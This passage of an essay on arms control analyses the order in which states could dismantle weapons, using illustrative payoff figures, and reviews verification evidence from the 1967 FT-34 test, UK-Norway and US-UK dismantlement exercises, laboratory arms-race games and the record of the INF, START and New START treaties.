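The first state faces weapons worth 3, so it can reduce its threat from 7 to 3. If it starts with A, it scraps all of A and a quarter of B. The weapons it keeps are worth 0.75 to it, so the second state can reduce its threat to 0.75. The weapons the second state keeps are worth 0.19, so the first state can then reduce its threat to 0.19.

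If the first state starts with B, it scraps all of B and again has a threat of 3. But it still has all of A, which is worth 2 to it, so the second state must retain a threat of 2. That takes two thirds of A, which is worth 1.33 to the first state, so the first state's threat after the third move is 1.33.

Both orders are safe at every move, but giving up B first takes 12 moves to bring both threats below one percent of their original level, compared with five if A goes first. If each move carries a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 22 percent with B first and 10 percent with A first.

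### Testing each weapon separately

The ordering rule assumes that both states can see every disposal. To illustrate what happens when they can't, we can apply the compliance condition to each weapon separately. States can safely eliminate a weapon when its detection rate times its response window is at least the temptation to cheat on it. The table uses invented figures and a temptation of 0.69 for both weapons.

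| | Detection rate per month | Response window | Rate × window | Chance of detection in time | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | 0.2 | 24 months | 4.8 | 99% | Yes |
| Stored warhead | 0.01 | 12 months | 0.12 | 11% | No |

Inspectors would need a detection rate of 0.058 a month for the warhead to pass, almost six times what they have. The warhead could also pass with a product of 0.12 if cheating were less tempting. With the usual payoffs of 3 for compliance and 1 for a race, a successful breakout would have to be worth no more than about 3.25.

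A hidden warhead is worth much less to a state that has no missile to carry it. If verified cuts in missiles reduced the value of a breakout with hidden warheads from 5 to 3.2, the temptation would fall to 0.095 and the warhead would pass, even though inspectors would be no better at finding it. So eliminating one weapon can make it safe to eliminate another. It can also make it unsafe, because a hidden weapon becomes more valuable as other weapons disappear.

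The verification test can conflict with the leverage rule. Suppose inspectors can check disposals of B, the more harmful weapon, but not of A, so both states keep A. They can still take turns reducing B, as long as each cut leaves a state with at least a quarter as much B as its rival has. Both then approach a payoff of −1, three quarters of the way from −4 to the full-disarmament payoff of 0. If inspectors could check only A, the states would approach −3, a quarter of the way. Leverage is a reason to give up the more harmful weapon last, but being able to verify its removal matters more.

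### First-strike weapons

A different argument is that states should first eliminate the weapons that make a crisis most dangerous. These are the ones that can destroy a rival's forces before the rival uses them, especially land-based missiles with several warheads each.

Suppose each state has 100 missiles with ten warheads each, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. By firing 20 missiles, the attacker can destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles and still have 80. If each state instead has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker that fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. A government that fears an attack therefore has good reason to launch first if the missiles carry ten warheads, but would disarm itself by doing so if they carry one.

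Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists made the same point in Ploughshares Fund's *Reducing Nukes*, warning that loading as many warheads as possible onto each launcher creates an incentive to launch first. American negotiators had already acted on this concern in the 1980s nuclear and space talks, where, according to Nitze, they proposed banning new heavy missiles because of their "destabilizing character". START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect and Russia withdrew in 2002, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) recounts.

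Deng and Conitzer's model leaves out this danger because it adds up the weapons' effects and assumes that no weapon can destroy another. If an attacker can destroy B in its silos, B provides little leverage, however much damage it could do if it survived. A state that follows the ordering rule should therefore count only the harm its weapons could still do after an attack.

The rule itself may also place first-strike weapons among the first to be eliminated. A missile that can disarm the rival is very useful to its owner, while a less accurate submarine missile may do as much harm in retaliation but have little other use. If the first-strike missile were worth 3 to its owner, the submarine missile were worth 0.5, and each did 4 units of harm to the rival, their ratios of value to harm would be 0.75 and 0.125, and the first-strike missile would go first. The two arguments conflict when a state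 values a threatening weapon mainly for the concessions it could get by giving the weapon up.

Karas (2001) describes an American dispute over this issue in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia National Laboratories report largely finished in 1998. The analysts Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wanted the United States to unilaterally withdraw the warheads that most threatened Russian silos, which were 500 W-87s on land-based missiles and about 400 W-88s on submarines. They also proposed halving the usual number of submarines at sea. They argued that the remaining warheads at sea could deter any nuclear attack, and that Russia would respond by taking most of its own missiles off high alert.

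Karas agreed that withdrawing the two warheads would make Russia less inclined to launch in a hurry, but he thought it wiser to trade them for Russian concessions in the next treaty. Such bargaining can be a reason to build weapons. Gottemoeller remarked in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that weapons sometimes "have to be built before they can be reduced".

The disagreement is about how much leverage a state needs. If a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack deter as well as a few thousand, the rest are surplus. Similarly, in the example with weapons A and B, each state's initial threat of 7 exceeds the required 3 by exactly the harm that B can do, so the first state can scrap B without exposing itself. The second state might not follow. Karas expected Russian leaders to resist cuts because their conventional forces were in decline and they were relying more on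 nuclear weapons. They might welcome American cuts because these narrowed the gap between the two arsenals, but refuse to reciprocate because that would widen it again.

An order of elimination that makes a crisis safer can also reduce one side's leverage faster than the other's. START II would have eliminated the missiles that carried most of Russia's land-based warheads. The United States would have kept submarine missiles with multiple warheads and, by Karas's account, a large advantage in its ability to add warheads to existing missiles. This doesn't by itself explain why the treaty failed, but it shows why Russia might have wanted a different order.

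Missile defences need a place in the sequence too. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, wrote that a stable transition must give states no compelling incentive to strike first and no incentive to acquire more weapons. They cited George Lewis's warning that missile defences could undermine both conditions once the largest arsenals fall below 500 warheads, because each state would doubt that enough of its missiles could get through and would then want more warheads. Ford saw defences as protection against a few hidden weapons. Both can be right, because a defence strong enough to stop a cheater's few missiles may also stop much of a small retaliatory force. If Lewis is right, limits on defences should come before very deep cuts in missiles.

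### Slow-to-rebuild weapons, and weapons taken off alert

Weapons that take years to rebuild seem good candidates for early elimination, because inspectors have more time to discover a secret attempt to restore them. But a state that destroys them too soon may be unable to recover if the agreement collapses. Which matters more depends on what the victim of a violation could use in response.

Suppose missiles take 24 months to rebuild and bombers take six, and more bombers could make up for the missing missiles. The victim needs a month to decide, the cheater needs a six-month lead, and the temptation is 0.69. If the states eliminate missiles first, a victim can respond by building bombers within seven months. Inspectors then have 24 + 6 − 7 = 23 months to detect secret missile work, and need a detection rate of only 0.030 a month. If the states have already abolished bombers and the factories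 that make them, the victim has to rebuild missiles too, which takes 25 months including the decision. The window shrinks to 24 + 6 − 25 = 5 months, and the required rate rises to 0.14 a month.

These numbers favour eliminating slow-to-rebuild weapons while a quicker substitute is still available. But the weapons that are quick to rebuild are then eliminated last. The window for detecting secret bomber work is only five months, at a stage when neither state has much else left to respond with.

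States can also disable weapons early and destroy them later. De-alerting increases the time needed to launch weapons that a state intends to keep, while deactivation disables weapons it intends to eliminate. The same measure can serve either purpose. According to Karas, taking the warheads off land-based missiles would delay the launch of one missile by hours or days, and restoring tens or hundreds of missiles would take weeks or months. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that if START II took effect, the missiles to be eliminated under the treaty would be deactivated by the end of 2003 and destroyed by the end of 2007.

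This arrangement would have reduced the immediate danger and given either state four years to reverse a mistake. A cheater could also have restored its missiles quickly during that time. Karas suggested that Russia might want to preserve the missiles partly as a hedge against the American ability to add warheads.

He was more sceptical about de-alerting weapons that states meant to keep. He asked whether each measure would be visible to the other side, affordable, safe for the forces on both sides and compatible with the treaty talks. He also asked whether both states could restore their weapons equally fast. If one needed a week and the other a month, the faster state might be tempted to attack during the three weeks between, and in a crisis both would rush to start restoring their weapons.

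None of the measures he examined convincingly met all these criteria. Removing the warheads from Russia's silo missiles, for instance, would leave the missiles as vulnerable as before, and Russia could no longer launch them when it detected an attack. The accurate American missiles on submarines would still be ready to fire.

Karas therefore recommended starting with weapons that both states had already agreed to eliminate. If neither state relies on them, it matters less how vulnerable they are or who can restore them faster. The argument is convincing as long as the elimination goes ahead, but START II never took effect. Its requirement to eliminate missiles never became binding, so a government that had disabled them early would have had to decide whether to restore them.

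### Launchers before warheads

American and Russian treaties began with launchers, which satellites could count. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) explains that negotiators avoided intrusive inspections of the warheads on board by assigning a standard number of them to each type of launcher, based on how many it could deliver. The limits did not cover shorter-range weapons or warheads in storage.

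Later treaties moved only part of the way towards counting warheads. Perry (2025) notes in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* that the INF Treaty had no provision for monitoring warheads. In 1997 the two governments agreed in principle to count actual warheads in START III, but the talks produced no treaty. Under New START, they declared how many warheads their missiles carried, and inspectors could check the number on individual missiles.

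Launchers resemble the silo missile in the verification test, and warheads resemble the stored warhead. Even when warheads are the real concern, watching the missiles may be easier. Karas considered moving warheads to a monitored storage site so that nobody could secretly put them back on missiles, but concluded that inspectors would still have to check the missiles because a state might have spare warheads elsewhere.

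Limiting launchers alone encourages states to put more warheads on each one. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missiles and bombers but let both sides keep adding warheads. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, says that deployed strategic weapons rose as a result from roughly 2,000 to between 10,000 and 12,000. The growth was in the kind of weapon that makes a first strike attractive. Limiting launchers first was the easiest order to verify, but it made the strategic balance less stable, and START II was partly an attempt to correct this.

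Uncounted warheads also let a country exceed a treaty's limits quickly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2020), an American research group, called the possibility of such rapid breakout a key flaw in New START's verification and wanted any future agreement to prevent it. Preventing breakout would lead negotiators towards limits on stored warheads, which are harder to verify than anything New START covered.

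Proposals for the next treaty differ on how much it should cover. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) recommended limiting it to strategic offensive arms, because talks that covered more might fail. American officials wanted a broader agreement. In 2020 they met Russian officials several times to discuss arms control, including possible limits on Russia's shorter-range weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

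The state of verification technology favours starting with launchers again and adding warheads later. *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, listed three American goals for a successor to New START, including keeping its limits on long-range delivery systems. HSToday's summary of the audit said that inspectors could begin with largely proven methods, but that devices that identify warheads by their radiation might need another five to ten years of development.

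Anderson and McDonald propose the reverse, leaving launchers alone and reducing each state's total stockpile of warheads by perhaps 20 percent every ten years. The United States and Russia would begin with warheads in long-term storage and those waiting to be dismantled. They argue that launchers deter an attack however many warheads they carry, because the other side cannot know the number, whereas stored warheads add little deterrence. At that pace, halving a stockpile would take 31 years. By their estimates, the American stockpile had shrunk by about 34 percent per decade since its peak and the Russian one by about 50 percent.

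Each state would lose little leverage by starting with retired warheads. Inspectors would have trouble finding any that a state kept, but a few extra old warheads would be worth little while both arsenals remained large. The proposal would also inspect storage sites less often than missile bases, to encourage states to keep warheads away from their missiles. Its main weakness is that it requires no state to give up its first-strike missiles.

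Better records could eventually make warheads easier to verify. In the system Perry describes, each state would give the other an encrypted record of every warhead and update it whenever the warhead moved or changed status. Mathematical proofs would show, without revealing secret details, that each update followed the treaty. The other state could occasionally demand to see selected entries and check them.

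A warhead that never entered the records would not appear in any of these checks. Perry responds that keeping a second, false inventory is risky, because a state might lose track of its own weapons or a foreign intelligence service might notice the discrepancy. This is a good reason to trust the records of thousands of warheads in regular use, but a weaker reason to believe that no one has set aside a handful.

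### Chemical weapons and the control of scarce inputs

The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies the order in which states must destroy their chemical weapons. Under its rules, set out in *A. Declarations* by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, unfilled munitions, specialised equipment and weapons based on less dangerous chemicals go first. States must start destroying these within a year and finish within five, in equal annual amounts. Weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals follow a slower schedule: at least 1 percent must be destroyed within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. A state could therefore still have 80 percent of its most dangerous weapons when the others were gone.

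The rules give "undiminished security" during destruction as one reason for the order, which fits the leverage rule. But they also mention building confidence and gaining experience, so leverage was not the only consideration. When the most dangerous weapons are left until last, any delay keeps them in existence longer. The convention took effect in 1997 and allowed the deadline to be extended to no more than 15 years after that. According to India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, was destroyed in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

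The same rules show how to count a weapon by its scarcest part. A binary chemical weapon makes its poison by mixing two less toxic chemicals. The convention designates one of them as the key component and counts each tonne of it as the amount of poison it could produce. When a state destroys some of the key component, it must destroy a matching amount of the other chemical. It must also destroy any surplus of the other chemical within two years of starting destruction.

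Nuclear weapons have a similar bottleneck in fissile material. If a state has enough material for 100 warheads and casings for 1,000, scrapping half the casings doesn't reduce the number of warheads it can build, but removing half the material cuts that number to 50. Advocates of controls on advanced AI chips reason in much the same way.

Stopping production is a good early step because both states keep their existing weapons and the leverage those provide. It also slows secret rebuilding of every kind of warhead. In the illustration above, a stored warhead had a 12-month window and a detection rate of 0.01. Suppose a cheater without hidden material first had to spend 18 months producing some, and this more noticeable work raised the average detection rate to 0.04. If the victim could respond as fast as before, the product of window and detection rate would rise from 0.12 to 30 × 0.04 = 1.2,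 well above the temptation of 0.69.

That improvement applies only to new warheads. A state that has kept finished warheads does not need a plant, and a state with a hidden stock of plutonium can skip the slowest part of the work. A state that keeps the material from dismantled warheads can also rebuild faster than one that has to produce more. Disposing of this material slows rebuilding for both states, but it also removes the quickest way for a victim of cheating to respond. This favours ending production early and disposing of existing material later, in matching amounts.

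## Experiments and exercises: how well inspectors detect cheating and how people respond

The earlier examples used invented detection rates. Governments have tried to measure real ones by staging inspections in which a host dismantles weapons, or pretends to, while inspectors judge whether it is cheating.

### Real and fake weapons in 1967

In the mid-1960s the United States offered to destroy enough nuclear weapons to move 60,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same with 40,000. Before letting Soviet inspectors watch the destruction, U.S. officials wanted to know how much the inspectors would learn and whether they would believe what they saw. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes Field Test FT-34, a four-month rehearsal held in 1967 at four American weapons plants.

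The organisers mixed 40 weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes. Teams of two or four inspectors, nearly all serving officers with experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry, examined each item before plant workers took it apart out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors had to call an item real unless they could give a reason to think it was fake. In the table, each level of access includes the ones above it, and the last column counts the classified facts inspectors could have learned over the whole process.

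| What inspectors could use | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | All calls correct | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the weapon only | 85% | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| Open access doors, Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| Photographs, neutron and gamma detectors | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 80% | 112 |

Inspectors who saw only the outside of the items were right less than 56 percent of the time, the score they would have got by calling every item real. They called 15 percent of the real weapons fake and detected only 3 percent of the fakes. Inspectors did much better with more access, but no team sorted a whole batch of 18 items correctly.

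The compliance condition with false alarms requires the chance of accusing a cheater to be at least 50 percent plus half the chance of accusing an innocent state. If we apply it to these figures, treating each item as a separate inspection and keeping the usual invented payoffs, radiation detectors narrowly fail (53 percent against a required 54) and X-rays pass (62 against 52.5). But even with the X-rays' 5 percent false-alarm rate, a state that honestly destroyed ten weapons would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false accusation, assuming independent errors.

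The detection rates also depend on how good the fakes were. The organisers used four types. They expected inspectors to recognise one by looking inside, one with radiation detectors and one from X-rays, but not to recognise the fourth at all. A real cheater would use only its best type, so the 62 percent detection rate for inspectors with X-rays probably overstates how often they would catch one.

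The X-rays raised the share of correct calls from 75 to 80 percent but nearly doubled the number of classified facts exposed. Experts later scored the information by its value to a foreign country, giving 27 points to inspection with radiation detectors, 97 to inspection with X-rays and 445 to full access to the disassembly. Five teams of specialists from the weapons laboratories judged the same items on paper. They stopped making mistakes only when they had complete information about the insides, and with X-rays alone they did no better than the officers.

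A purpose-built plant would protect secrets mainly when inspectors saw very little. The agency estimated that a host could cut the number of facts exposed to inspectors who saw only the outside from 34 to one by masking the weapons, blending materials and cleaning work areas. Even then, 59 facts would still be exposed to inspectors with X-rays.

Inspectors did worst in the laboratory, where they used the host's equipment to check the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. The host falsified 187 steps in these analyses, and the inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment failed or a technician made a mistake. A team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 falsifications they faced. Specialists thought a host could overstate the uranium-235 by about 5 percent before skilled inspectors would probably notice. A declared transfer of 40,000 kilograms could then be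 roughly 1,900 kilograms short.

Weighing was no substitute, because the weights inspectors recorded for a batch of weapons and for what came out differed by up to 800 pounds. That was only 3 percent of the batch's weight, but nearly as much as all the fissile material in it. The agency concluded that inspectors needed sensitive scales for the fissile material and their own laboratory.

The laboratory result was the more serious failure, because the proposal was really about material. In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff memo on the test, an official recalled that the government had already decided it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amounts of material were transferred. He saw no way to be certain that a weapon was real without firing it.

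FT-34 is unusually informative because its hosts did cheat, but they followed a script and cheated only at places the inspectors were visiting, so the test did not measure whether inspectors would find weapons hidden elsewhere. The inspectors had also just taken a refresher course on American weapon design. Soviet inspectors would have known less about what to look for, though they might have had more reason to be suspicious.

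### Rehearsals with mock warheads

Forty years later Britain and Norway began what Hoibraten (2011) called the first collaboration between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state on verifying warhead dismantlement. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the non-nuclear inspector. According to the UK Government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, the two teams met in December 2008 to negotiate what inspectors could do and to visit the facilities. In June 2009 the British team returned to monitor the dismantlement of one notional warhead in a mock-up plant.

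The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the second visit included the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers. These devices take a sensitive measurement, process it and show inspectors only an agreed result. If they work, inspectors can use radiation detectors without seeing the kind of readings that revealed so much in FT-34.

The exercise used only one notional warhead, so it could not yield an error rate. It was better suited to testing whether a host and an inspector could agree on workable procedures. The partners had also chosen to start with what they considered the easiest task. Dismantling many warheads over several years would give a host more chances to substitute fakes and inspectors more chances to make mistakes.

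The United States and Britain ran a more adversarial exercise in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played a country called Tachonia and the British played one called Avalonia. The two sides negotiated which measuring instruments and seals to use, then the procedures for using them. Tachonian monitors then visited to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concluded that the participants' confidence "could be easily disrupted". If that happens between allies playing roles, it is likely to happen between rivals, and a monitor who loses confidence may raise a false alarm even when every instrument works.

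Later exercises involved more countries. The United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held LETTERPRESS in 2017, and France and Germany hosted NuDiVe in 2019 and 2022. Participants in both rehearsed inspection procedures on stand-ins for nuclear weapons. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) reports that participants in another exercise concluded that existing technologies and procedures should allow several countries to monitor dismantlement together, although tough challenges remained. Their conclusion is an informed opinion, which is weaker evidence than a count of how many fakes inspectors caught.

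### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

In FT-34, better evidence about a weapon came with more exposure of its design. One way to avoid this is to compare a warhead with another that both sides accept as real, and show inspectors only whether the two match. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built and tested a device for this (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026).

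1. The two sides choose a reference warhead, for example by taking one from a randomly selected deployed weapon. A state is unlikely to keep fakes on its own missiles.
2. A generator sends short pulses of neutrons through the warhead, or a part of it, to a detector about two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so the arrival time of a neutron shows its energy.
3. The device counts the neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse, at energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. It also counts those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither of the main uranium isotopes absorbs strongly. It discards all the others.
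4. Inspectors divide the first count by the second. The more uranium-235 there is in the beam, the lower the ratio. They then measure the warhead due for dismantlement in the same way and test whether the two ratios agree.

The ratio could reveal information about the warheads, so a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness stays in the beam during both measurements. Matching warheads still produce matching measurements, but inspectors cannot calculate the amount of uranium in either warhead from the ratio.

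Both sides also have to trust the device. An ordinary digital instrument has millions of microscopic parts, any of which could store secrets or falsify a result. Kowitt and colleagues built theirs from about 500 components large enough to check by X-ray or by taking them apart, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. The inspecting side could supply ten copies, and the host would dismantle eight. If two copies had been doctored, the chance that the host left exactly those two intact would be one in 45.

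Kowitt and colleagues tested the method on metal plates. Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 (standard error 0.008), and depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake, gave 0.482 (standard error 0.016). The gap is six times the combined error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Two measurements of the enriched uranium on different days agreed, so a genuine item would have passed. These results come only from the two days when the neutron generator was stable. At other times its output varied by more than 15 percent.

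Telling enriched from depleted uranium is easier than the test inspectors would face in practice, because a cheater would choose a closer imitation. Suppose a fake changed the ratio by only a quarter as much. If inspectors were willing to falsely reject 5 percent of real warheads, an equally precise measurement would catch this fake about a third of the time. Restoring the six-to-one margin would take roughly 16 times as much counting. Inspectors can therefore catch subtler fakes by measuring for longer, without collecting more kinds of data, which was not an option with X-ray plates.

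The device has not yet been tested on plutonium, on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape, or on anything as complicated as a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues expect it to work on plutonium, which absorbs neutrons at similar energies. An earlier version of the method dealt with false shapes by measuring an object from several random angles, but nobody has tried this with the new circuit.

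Perry reports that a prototype for encrypted warhead records was presented to the US State Department in 2023. It uses both an American and a Russian encryption standard so that neither country has to trust the other's. The records cannot prove that the object in a container is a warhead, but the neutron test could supply that proof for each warhead as it reached the dismantlement plant.

### Fear and first strikes in the laboratory

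Inspections matter only if people respond to the findings, and experiments with paid volunteers give some evidence about how they respond. For *Arms Races and Conflict*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds of a game. Players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round and could spend one dollar on a "rocket".

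For another 1.50, a player could strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90 percent of later earnings. If the striker had fewer, only the striker suffered these losses, and if the numbers were equal, both players did. Striking never earned money, so players who cared only about their earnings, and expected the same of each other, would neither arm nor strike.

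| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | 7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | 7.60 |
| Rockets are visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | 2.43 |
| The same, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | 3.27 |

Many players armed and struck anyway, apparently because they feared that the other player would do so first. When rockets were visible, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs, and in nine of those the leader struck immediately. When rockets were hidden, one player was ahead in 16 pairs, but no leader struck. The three strikes in that version all destroyed both players, and one striker said the strike was a mistake.

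In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, countries that could observe each other's stocks held fewer weapons. In the laboratory, players who could see each other's rockets spent about as much on average as players who could not, but they struck far more often. A player who could see that they were ahead knew that a strike was safe, whereas a player who could not see the other's rockets risked self-destruction by striking. Coe and Vaynman have a similar worry that inspections can help an attacker.

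But the game had no agreement to verify and no inspectors, so it does not show whether more inspection deters cheating. Any lead was also decisive, even half a rocket, whereas two states with weapons that could survive an attack would have much less to fear from a small imbalance. The experiment is most relevant to the end of a disarmament process, when a few extra weapons might be enough to win and taking turns to disarm leaves one side briefly ahead. In the version with a head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. The stronger player may have felt safer when the weaker one could not overturn the lead in one round.

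Trade cut the number of strikes by more than half, even though one player always had an advantage. Trading let the pair divide seven dollars each round instead of taking their separate earnings, and a strike permanently ended trade. In terms of the compliance condition, trade raised the payoff from mutual compliance and so reduced the temptation to break out.

The players earned about 31.50 Australian dollars on average for an hour. A student who strikes because of nerves or curiosity loses very little, while a government would have to weigh millions of deaths and persuade its own officials. Since the stakes were small in every version of the experiment, the differences between versions are more informative than the strike rates.

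Researchers have also begun to test language models in games of this kind. In the board game Welfare Diplomacy, models from 2023 did well together, but a player that broke the peace could exploit them. The game is a promising early design for such tests, but those models are long out of date, and their play is poor evidence of how a government would behave.

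## What the treaty record shows about verification

The treaty record is better evidence than exercises of how verification works between rivals. Governments bound by treaties have had their own reasons to cheat, and several have done so, whereas the host in an exercise cheats because the organisers tell it to. But the treaty record is hard to interpret, because undetected violations are missing from it and states chose which weapons to open to inspection.

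### Who inspects, and how closely

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817. A group at Uppsala University led by Magnus Öberg released the database in 2024 and extended it in 2025. The group categorized the provisions of each agreement. For 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015, it recorded who inspects, what the inspection is for and how much access the inspectors get.

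About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students analysed the data over two days in April 2026. Their results are preliminary, and the teams disagree on some details. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 31 agreements with such mechanisms, while *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) counts 33.

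Who inspects depends mostly on how many states take part. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements, they do so in only 53 percent. Bodies created by the treaty handle another 26 percent, and existing outside bodies handle 21 percent. Two rivals can trade visits, but dozens of states would struggle to organise visits between every pair. A state can also dismiss an accusation from a rival more easily than one from a neutral body.

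International inspectors also run nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which are visits prompted by a suspicion of cheating, though they run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded one.

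A third study, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examined whether states verify agreements more closely when the weapons are more dangerous. It scored agreements from 0 to 100 using six features. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. The table gives some of the scores, rounded.

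| Agreement | Score | What it lets states check |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Inspections of missiles, bombers and warhead numbers |
| New START | 57 | The same, with simpler rules |
| INF Treaty | 54 | Inspections of missile bases, factories and eliminations |
| 2015 Iran deal | 49 | International inspections of nuclear sites |
| Open Skies | 36 | Observation flights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | No inspections |
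| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | Inspections of any station at any time |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | Mainly observation |

The score is a better measure of what a treaty provides for than of the chance of catching a cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet it scores higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets states inspect each other's stations at any time. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute such outliers to the politics of the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, while agreements with many parties got weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

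The number of new agreements with verification has fallen sharply since the 1990s. In their study of 128 treaties, Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They use "independent" loosely, since they name the INF Treaty and START among the achievements of the period, and under both the parties inspected each other. The count also covers only new agreements, not continuing verification. Inspections under START I continued until December 2009, and the IAEA still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But the Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia agreed on lower warhead limits, had no verification provisions, according to NTI, an American non-profit group.

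Wan and colleagues conclude that strong verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. This may be right, but the database can't be used to test it, because it contains only agreements that states reached, not failed negotiations. It also can't show what made an agreement succeed, because it records what inspectors were allowed to do but not what they found or how governments responded. One has to look at individual treaties to learn that.

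### What inspectors did under the missile treaties

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors also checked the initial declarations and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, up to thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and inspected shipments leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

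At missile bases, inspectors also had to tell the banned SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one. Plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, and three warheads produce a different neutron pattern around the missile than one does. Inspectors could therefore identify the missile with a neutron detector and barely disrupt the base (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A missile without warheads would have given no such signal, so at the factory inspectors relied on the sensor that measured the second stage.

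START I, which took effect in 1994, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the treaty's 74-page inspection protocol made its verification the most detailed up to then. Each year a party could make up to 15 visits to check the declared data and up to ten to count the warheads on a missile. The two sides also shared the data that missiles transmit during test flights. They completed the cuts by the deadline of 5 December 2001 (Arms Control Association, *START I at a Glance*).

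New START allowed 18 inspections each year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. The State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, dated October, shows that the United States had so far made 14 and Russia 12. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state secretly overloads one missile in ten, and that inspectors choose ten missiles at random over a year. They have a 65 percent chance of picking at least one overloaded missile, but only a 10 percent chance if the state overloads one in a hundred. Ten visits can therefore deter a violation large enough to matter between two arsenals of 1,550 warheads, but they will probably miss small ones.

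### After detection

In his 1961 article "After Detection — What?", Ikle argued that detection deters a violator only through its consequences. A working paper from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, adds a step between detection and response, in which somebody has to decide whether the suspicious activity is illegal. The paper describes detection as largely technical, and the decision and the response as largely political.

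The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of failed detection. The Soviet Union was a sponsor of the Biological Weapons Convention, but by the time the treaty took effect in March 1975, the Soviet government was already expanding its secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials voiced suspicions the next year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

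The convention gave nobody the right to inspect. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The first detailed inside account came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Scientists then traced where the Sverdlovsk victims had been, and reported in 1994 that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

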